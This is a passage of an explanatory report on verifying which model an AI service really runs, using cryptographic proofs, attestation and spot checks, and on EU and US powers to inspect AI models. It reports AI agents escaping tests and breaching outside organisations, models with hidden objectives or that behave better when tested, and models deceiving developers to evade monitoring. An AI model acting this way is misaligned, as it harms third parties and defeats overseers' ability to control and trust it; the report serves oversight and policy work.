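When Gao and colleagues quantized or watermarked five open models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected every swap between different model families, but only 75% of swaps between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. This is a weakness in practice, because a provider trying to cut costs might well replace a large model with a small one from the same family.

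In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test flagged 11 services, whereas its 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two flags if all 31 were running Meta's weights. Some of the 11 were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

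### When statistical tests fail

Nobody outside the developer has reference weights for a closed model, but an auditor can still compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined a fingerprinting method with the test by Gao and colleagues, which it applied to three services. Both methods gave signs that one service was not running the real GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled.

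An embedded evaluator could save a few hundred answers from the version it examined and compare them with the public service later. But that would work badly if the provider swapped only some of the answers. If a share *s* of a service's answers comes from another model, the formula above gives:

difference = *s*² × the difference if every answer came from the other model

With 1% of answers swapped, the difference is one ten-thousandth as large as with all of them swapped. The auditor would need roughly 10,000 times as many answers to detect it, or about 2.5 million instead of 250.

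A dishonest provider might also recognise the test. Few customers send the same 25 fragments of Wikipedia ten times each, so the provider could answer those requests with the genuine model. Gao and colleagues released software that lets users run the test on their own prompts, which are harder to recognise.

A checker with white-box access can do better by recalculating the model's activations and comparing them with a fingerprint that the provider sends with each answer. Song considers such methods effective only if the checker has the weights, the full context (including any hidden instructions) and the random numbers used to choose the words. Customers of a closed model don't have these.

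### Commitments

A commitment fixes which model the provider is referring to, without revealing the model. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string.

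Providers can commit to a large model in pieces by using a Merkle tree. They divide the weights into blocks, hash each block, and repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With about a million blocks, confirming that one block belongs to the committed model takes about 20 further hashes and doesn't require anyone to see the other blocks.

An evaluator could check that the weights it tested match the company's cryptographic commitment, then print the commitment in its report so that the company could not later pass off another model as the one tested. To show which model answered a particular customer, the company would also have to prove that the committed weights produced the answer.

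### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks you whether they have switched places. You can always answer correctly. Someone who could see no difference would have to guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Your friend ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

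To prove a long computation, the provider turns the record of every step into polynomials, which are formulas such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. The verifier then checks whether these satisfy certain equations at randomly chosen values of *x*. A few checks are enough because two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can agree at no more than *d* values:

chance of missing a false record ≤ *d* ÷ number of possible values of *x*

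If *d* is a million and there are 2⁶⁴ possible values, a single check has at most about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of missing the falsehood, so a cheater is very unlikely to hide even one wrong step among billions of correct ones. The provider also adds random numbers to the record so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

The provider and verifier do not have to be online at the same time. The provider can hash its own commitments and use the result to select the random checks. Changing anything in the record changes the hash and therefore the checks, so the provider cannot plan around them.

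The provider still sees the customer's prompt when it produces a proof of this kind. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system for language models, hides the weights, the intermediate values and optionally the customer's input, but only from whoever verifies the proof.

### How FlashProve works

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The process has four steps:

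1. *Commit.* The provider spends about 39 minutes calculating a commitment to the weights. Customers download it once, as a file of 6.5 MB.
2. *Answer.* The provider runs the model and sends the customer the reply.
3. *Prove.* Later, the provider proves a batch of replies together, loading the weights onto a single graphics processor (GPU) one layer at a time.
4. *Verify.* The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply, without a GPU or the weights.

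Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that proving a batch of 24 requests takes about 221 to 226 seconds on one Nvidia H100, or about 111 tokens a second. Proving a single request runs at only 17 tokens a second. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens (a few kilobytes of text). Verification takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer is enough.

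Before FlashProve, the only existing proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves 24 requests together.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one to keep the weights hidden. A popular service could reach that limit quickly.

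Customers also have to trust that the verification software is correct. Claude helped build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so people still have to compare them. The team has not formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug there should not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose information about the weights.

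FlashProve could also let customers check which model an audit product runs on. Сизов gives the example of a developer who claims that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked some software for weaknesses. With a proof, the developer could show that the named model produced the result. However, Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve, and Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress.

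### What each proof covers

The limit of 1,024 tokens, which includes the request, is about 750 English words. That is enough for a short question and answer, but too little for most of the 30-turn conversations in a Petri audit or a session with a coding agent.

FlashProve also checks less of a reply than a customer might assume. According to Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* describes a rival system, each FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely words that most chat services use. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of a shorter reply.

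Sable proves every token, as well as the random choices and where the reply should stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a provider using it for a closed model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, where a customer wants to know whether a hosting company is running the published version. FlashProve covers less of each reply, but a company could use it without revealing its model's weights.

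FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs apply to that version. A proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, but ordinary AI models use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. On a typical computer, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. The order can change with the chip and with how many customers' requests it processes together.

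The whole-number version behaves a little differently from the ordinary 16-bit model. On two sets of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's most likely next token differed in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable, which ran a different model, the figure was 13.7%, though scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the ordinary version's. A provider could serve the whole-number version to everyone, but then evaluators would need to test that version. If it serves the ordinary version, it may be unable to prove some answers that it produced honestly.

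### Seventy times what?

Constantin reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Pogorelec explains that the factor was about 72 across runs and 94 at the heaviest load tested. Both figures compare FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Running the model normally takes less GPU time per token under heavy load, which raises the factor.

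Song describes the baseline differently, as the time vLLM needs for "prefill", in which a model reads all the tokens of a text at once. The model writes a reply one token at a time, which takes more GPU time per token. If the baseline is prefill alone, "running the model normally" is a misleading description, and the factor would be lower than 70 for a service that mostly writes long replies. Prefill is still a reasonable baseline for FlashProve, which also processes a finished text all at once.

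Solberg shows how much the slowdown from proving depends on the baseline. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. That is 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software takes for the same work, and about 90 times as long as the faster program SGLang takes with the ordinary model. For another model, the factor is 17 if the baseline includes writing 16 tokens, which Solberg's software does slowly, and 41 if it includes only prefill.

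The time or cost of each proof is more useful for comparing two systems. Solberg puts Sable's cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. FlashProve uses about nine seconds of an H100 for 1,024 tokens. With either system, proving every answer from a service with millions of users would be expensive, but proving a sample would be affordable.

### Checking a sample of the computation

*FlashProve-Next*, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, is meant to avoid the whole-number replacement. The provider runs its ordinary model and records intermediate results, then proves a random sample of the steps. Each step passes if its result is within the normal range of rounding error.

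The price is a weaker guarantee. If a share *b* of the computation is wrong and the proof covers *k* random steps, then:

chance that the provider escapes = (1 − *b*)^*k*

By default, Song's system reliably catches a provider only if at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, breaks the rules. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and stay within the limit. Song argues that most realistic cheating far exceeds this limit, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong, while mixing two models word by word would save less money and require keeping both loaded. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would increase the sampled steps from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6.

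The prototype is also far from commercial scale. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not finished proving that the fastest version keeps everything hidden.

### Trusted hardware

A chip can also vouch for a computation. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It works as follows:

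1. The chip hashes the program that it is about to run. Engineers call the result a measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer has built in. The signed statement is an attestation.
3. An outsider uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program that was supposed to run.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, applies this to safety tests. The developer loads its model into the protected area and the auditor loads its test questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The program runs the test and releases the score with an attestation. A customer can later ask for an attestation that the service is running the same model. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

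This solves two problems with ordinary audits. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor can't steal the weights. Ghanem and Al-Bander reserve their top grade for evidence that nobody could alter without defeating hardware of this kind. Hardware attestation is also much faster than a cryptographic proof, because the chip runs the model once, as usual, whereas producing a proof takes 70 times as long as that run.

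Attestation, however, requires the outsider to trust more people. Song points out that it relies on the chip maker to protect its secret keys, write sound firmware and prevent leaks through side channels, such as patterns in power use or timing. Anyone who extracts a key could sign false attestations. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematical assumptions and a correct verifier, regardless of who made the chip.

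The measurement must also cover everything that determines which model answers. If it includes the program but not the weights, the provider can load another model without changing the measurement. If the program can pass requests to another computer, even an accurate measurement does not show which model answered. Someone independent also has to read the program and publish the expected measurement, so that the outsider can compare it with the one the provider's hardware reports.

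Companies already use attestation in their own systems. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server the credentials it needs only after the server's attestation matches Google's internal reference values. Song states that attestation does not extend to Google's AI chips (TPUs), but that claim seems too broad, because noze describes a protected TPU platform in this system. The system lets Google keep unapproved software off its servers, but it doesn't by itself show customers which model they are using. Google also designs the chips and runs the service, so a customer who relied on its attestations would be trusting Google for both.

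### Proving facts about hidden data

An auditor may want to know what data a model was trained on, as well as which model answered. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets a company answer such questions while keeping its data and weights secret. The company first publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data or the model. The company runs it privately and publishes the result with a second proof that the result is correct.

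For example, a photographer could ask whether a particular picture is in the training data. The company could not hide the picture by committing to a dataset without it, because training on that dataset would give different weights and the first proof would fail. The photographer would learn whether the picture is in the data but nothing about the other pictures.

The auditor still has to turn the question into an exact calculation. A search for identical files would miss a cropped copy of the photograph, and a valid proof would then confirm the misleading answer "no". ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Proving the entire training of a large language model would be far more work, because the provider would have to prove a vast number of training steps instead of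 one answer.

### Spot checks

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer to face a serious risk of getting caught. Suppose 1% of its answers come from a swapped model, and an auditor picks 300 answers at random and demands a proof for each. The provider escapes only if all 300 come from the right model:

chance of catching at least one swap = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Share of answers swapped | Chance of detection with 300 proofs | Proofs needed for a 95% chance |
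|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of proofs needed depends on how rare the swaps are and hardly at all on the size of the service, so a company with a billion answers a day needs about as many proofs as one with a million. If each request and answer fitted into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, 300 proofs would take 13 batches, or about 48 minutes on one H100. Detecting a 1% swap by comparing answers statistically would take millions of samples.

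The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. If it did, it could use the genuine model for those 300 and the cheaper one for everything else, and every proof would pass. FlashProve suits a surprise check because the provider can produce a proof after it has sent the answer. One way to organise the check is this:

1. Every day, the provider publishes a commitment to a log of all its requests and answers, so that it can't rewrite the log later.
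2. Only then does someone else draw the random numbers that select 300 entries.
3. The provider has to prove each of them by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

If the provider drew the numbers itself, it could keep drawing until the selection contained no swapped answers. Each draw in the example has about a 5% chance of missing them all, so the provider would need about 20 attempts on average. Song's default setting, in which the provider's own hash selects the steps, accounts for up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts, which is one reason it needs so many samples.

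Without the rule on missing proofs, a dishonest provider could blame a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a swapped answer. But the rule would also punish an honest provider whose ordinary model sometimes differs from the whole-number version that FlashProve can prove. A dishonest provider could also leave swapped answers out of the log, but customers can guard against this by checking that the log includes their own answers.

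Random checks of real conversations also raise a privacy problem, because the auditor normally needs the request and the reply to verify a proof. Customers could verify their own answers instead and report any failures, but the provider might be able to guess which customers never check.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof links an answer to a set of weights but doesn't show that the model is safe. The model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained to have a hidden objective would pass FlashProve's check as easily as any other. So would a model that recognises safety tests and behaves better during them, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour.

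Proofs also cannot make up for a test in which the auditor asked the wrong question or counted incorrectly. Endorsed could prove that employers use exactly the scorer that Warden audited, but this would not resolve the mismatch in Warden's race table.

The customer's experience also depends on software around the model. A company can keep the committed weights but weaken the filter that blocks dangerous answers. Song would also commit the provider to its hidden instructions and sampling rule, but the first version leaves out separate models, such as content filters, which would need further commitments.

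Even 300 valid proofs do not show that the unchecked answers came from the same model. If a provider used a different model for everyone in a country that accounted for 0.5% of its traffic, 300 random checks would miss it 22% of the time. An auditor worried about this should take a separate sample from each country.

A company can also run models that never answer customers. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. To rule out other uses, regulators would also have to know how many chips the company has and account for any time when those chips produced no proofs. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so proofs attached to customers' answers would not have revealed it.

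## Legal powers to inspect AI models in the EU and the United States

A company can turn down an evaluator's request or decline to produce a cryptographic proof, but it can't lawfully refuse a regulator with the power to inspect. The European Union has had such powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The United States has a California law on reporting incidents, a voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House, and three bills that Congress has not passed.

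### The European Commission's powers

General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots and AI agents, can perform many different tasks. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Act's duties for their developers began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

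The European Commission publishes the current text of its powers online. It uses them through its AI Office, and they increase in severity:

1. *Request documents.* Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying.
2. *Evaluate the model.* Under *Article 92*, it can test the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.
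3. *Request changes.* Under *Article 93*, it can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. *Impose a fine.* Under *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum fine for withholding information or access as for any other offence, not the 1% given in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Refusing an inspection can therefore lead to as large a fine as the breach it would have revealed.

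An inspector would learn little about a language model from its source code alone, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the European Commission can request the weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. The Commission can also request every level of access that the company's own employees have. By contrast, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not even query the model mainly responsible, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

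The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging of the inspectors' activity. This makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions or work out which results the inspectors have seen. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

### Who inspects, and what the public learns

When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer, and any contract the expert has had with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, so the work that has made them good at inspecting frontier models may also make them less likely to be appointed. The Commission can instead appoint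 members of its scientific panel, most of whom, it says, work in academia.

OpenAI and Anthropic can redact the reports of the evaluators they invite in, but in formal EU proceedings the Commission has the final say on redactions. The regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe what it has redacted. If the Commission finds that the information is not secret, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it can publish the information after giving the company a week to object. Business secrets otherwise stay confidential, so the public may learn the Commission's decision but see little of the evidence for it.

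The Commission can use these powers to investigate, but the Act does not require it to inspect every model regularly. Regular outside testing depends more on the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they will meet their duties. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

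The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories also promise to give suitable evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against good-faith testing or publication. This resembles the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. But the company still chooses its evaluators, and companies could often use the second exception while qualified evaluators are scarce.

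### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that by 1 September, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

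Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A Claude model had reached the internet during a test and got into the systems of three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

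The Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) summarises that report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hacked any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information in these two cases, which is the first of its powers, and was still assessing the replies.

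### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either incident because both happened during tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. These exclusions are meant to let researchers experiment without first meeting rules written for products.

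One of the Commission's possible answers is that Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real companies' systems. But the Act describes such testing as a temporary trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Code of Practice requires developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If a company later sells the model in the EU, the Commission could argue that a careless test breached these duties. People familiar with the matter similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

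This argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release, and such a model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. The Commission might argue instead that the company had put the model into service internally. Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, thinks that the Act arguably applies once a company starts using a model in its own work, unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research. Testing before that point arguably remains exempt. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so it may be hard to apply to a model that only staff in California use. Pistillo considers whether using the model's output in the EU would be enough for the Act to apply.

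The companies' records of how they used the models could therefore decide the matter. If OpenAI's staff were already relying on the unreleased model for everyday work, the Commission would have a stronger case than if they had only tested it. No court has settled the question. The exemption makes sense for a small experiment that can harm nobody outside the laboratory, but much less sense for a test in which agents attack another company, because the people at risk are no safer just because the model was not yet for sale.

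### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, relies more on routine checks. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous year. The platform chooses the auditor and may remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission receives the complete version.

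Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. A platform can ask for changes to a request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem. Other eligible researchers have a right to study data that is public on the platform.

Enforcing the right to public data has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Among other breaches, it found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, and that X's official procedure obstructed them unnecessarily. The fine showed that the Commission would defend outside research, but it could not make up for the two years researchers had lost, which included the European Parliament elections of June 2024.

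If a case against an AI developer takes two years, the developer may have replaced the model several times by the end. The power to order urgent measures could reduce this delay, but only if the Commission has enough early evidence to use it. Christoph warns that the AI Office is also at a disadvantage compared with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which had more staff and years of experience with competition law.

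### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. Pistillo points out that the law mentions internal use explicitly, while the AI Act does not. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These cover four situations:

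- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves the term for risks such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke the behaviour.

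According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty because the definition is so narrow. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The deception clause may not apply either. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not designed the test to make them deceive it, which fits the clause, but METR's investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The clause also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

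A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents, let them break into another business and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The law also doesn't give California the power to test models or require outside audits. Companies only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, if they use any. The narrow definition of a reportable incident spares officials from receiving a report of every failed test, which may cause them to overlook the serious ones. Lawmakers could add successful attacks on other companies to the definition without creating many more reports, because these attacks are easy to distinguish from ordinary failed tests.

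### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

AI companies have pledged in a voluntary accord with the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the pledge easier to check, since anyone can ask in January 2027 which auditor each company has hired, but the answer won't show how thorough the audits are.

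All three main bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who checks the models and when.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Trahan | Independent auditors, in the original July version | No binding federal safety standards |
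| MONITOR Act | Schiff | The regulator, before release | A model needs government approval before the company can release it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and incident reports and was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releases. Requiring a licence before release would do little about harm from a model that the company never releases. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to notice such a model, and the company could not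 dismiss them as it can dismiss METR, but most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three was law on 4 December 2026. Congress has been slow to vote on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. AI companies are also trying to influence the legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's support for inspection evidently depends partly on who sets the terms, since it has given METR more access than any law required.

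### Whether the laws reach oversight tools

Most of these laws concern models and apply to oversight tools only indirectly. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model that a company uses as an LLM judge. It can also ask about internal safeguards and monitoring, as it has in requests to AI companies. But a vendor that sells a small hate-speech classifier, or a bias-auditing platform like Warden's, does not provide a general-purpose model, so Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power over it.

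The Digital Services Act goes further in requiring large platforms to include their moderation systems in their risk assessments and publish error rates for automated moderation. Auditors check whether platforms have met these duties. But the law binds the platform, not the company that sells it the filter. An auditor could find that a platform's filter misses half of all implicit hate speech, and the vendor's other customers would learn this only if they read the report.

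SB 53 requires a report if a model deceives its developer to defeat the monitoring, under the conditions above, but does not require anyone to test the monitoring in advance. New York's hiring law covers the scoring tool but not the software that audits it. The SAFE AI Act might reach further than any of these. If the final text gives them the authority, evaluators who work inside a company could examine its monitoring as well as its models.

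### Objections from industry

The EU's rules address companies' usual objection about secrecy by limiting access to what suits the evaluation's purpose and requiring experts to keep information confidential and secure. The Commission's power to make companies disable logging is harder to defend on security grounds, because if someone stole an inspector's credentials and copied the model's weights, the company might not notice. The Commission may use this power only as far as it needs to protect the evaluation. It could reduce the risk further by having inspectors work on the company's premises or letting a third party keep the logs.

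Companies also object to the cost of complying, particularly if every state or country has its own rules. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. Lawmakers can address most of this objection by exempting small developers from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does. The original FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the developer's size. Companies have a stronger objection to duplication, since several regulators could ask for the same tests in different formats. Regulators could accept one another's results, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a competent test.

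The hardest objection to answer is that regulators lack the skill to inspect frontier models. Agence Europe reports that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Given how long METR took to study one question at Anthropic, the office could not examine more than 30 companies in similar depth at once. Christoph adds that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess these models. He cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

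Inexperienced inspectors can approve a dangerous model or demand changes that make a safe one worse. But a shortage of experts is a reason to hire and train more, and to inspect the riskiest models first. Companies can help by lending computing power and documenting their systems well. They also compete for the same experts, often offering salaries that public agencies cannot match, so the shortage may continue even if governments spend more.

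## What outside checks mean for public trust

Most people who depend on an AI system will never read an audit of it. They may see a certificate, a news story or a regulator's decision, and they have to judge whether that is a good reason to trust the system.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person, company or product, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that the goal should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the rest. She considers more trust a poor goal because people who trust a dishonest company more are worse off. To place trust well, people need evidence of whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, since a company may be reliable at keeping its chatbot online but unreliable at reporting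 its safety failures.

O'Neill doubts that openness alone will increase trust, because most people can't assess what an institution publishes, and staff who expect publication may write evasive records. O'Neill considers deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy, and wants institutions to answer to people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. This argument supports confidential inspection of closed AI systems.

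Passing an audit should raise people's confidence in a system more if faulty systems rarely pass. Suppose half of all moderation filters are sound, and 95% of the sound ones pass an audit. If only 10% of the faulty ones pass, a certified filter has a 90% chance of being sound. If 80% of the faulty ones pass, the certificate could look the same, but the chance is 54%, barely above the 50% before the audit.

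### Comfort in place of knowledge

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can provide comfort instead of knowledge. Auditing had spread through British public services, and Power observed that auditors often examined an organisation's procedures and records instead of its work, because these were easier to check. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. An audit could then be completed without anyone learning, for example, whether a school taught well. When a scandal revealed that an audit had missed something, people usually demanded more audits.

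Some checks on AI provide little information about how well a system works. A certificate for a company's AI management system doesn't give any product's error rate, and some of New York's hiring audits used scores from a random-number function. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) that making AI systems verifiable can even undermine accountability. They point out that competition tempts developers to overstate how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

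The best reply to Power is that audits produce more knowledge when auditors have reasons to report accurately. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

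A second technician can repeat a pollution measurement, but a judgement about whether an AI model is deceptive is harder to define and repeat. Still, the experiment suggests that the failure Power identified is common in audits but not inevitable. It also gives the public a reason to ask, of any audit, whether the auditor could have reported a bad result without losing the client.

### Labels and stated trust

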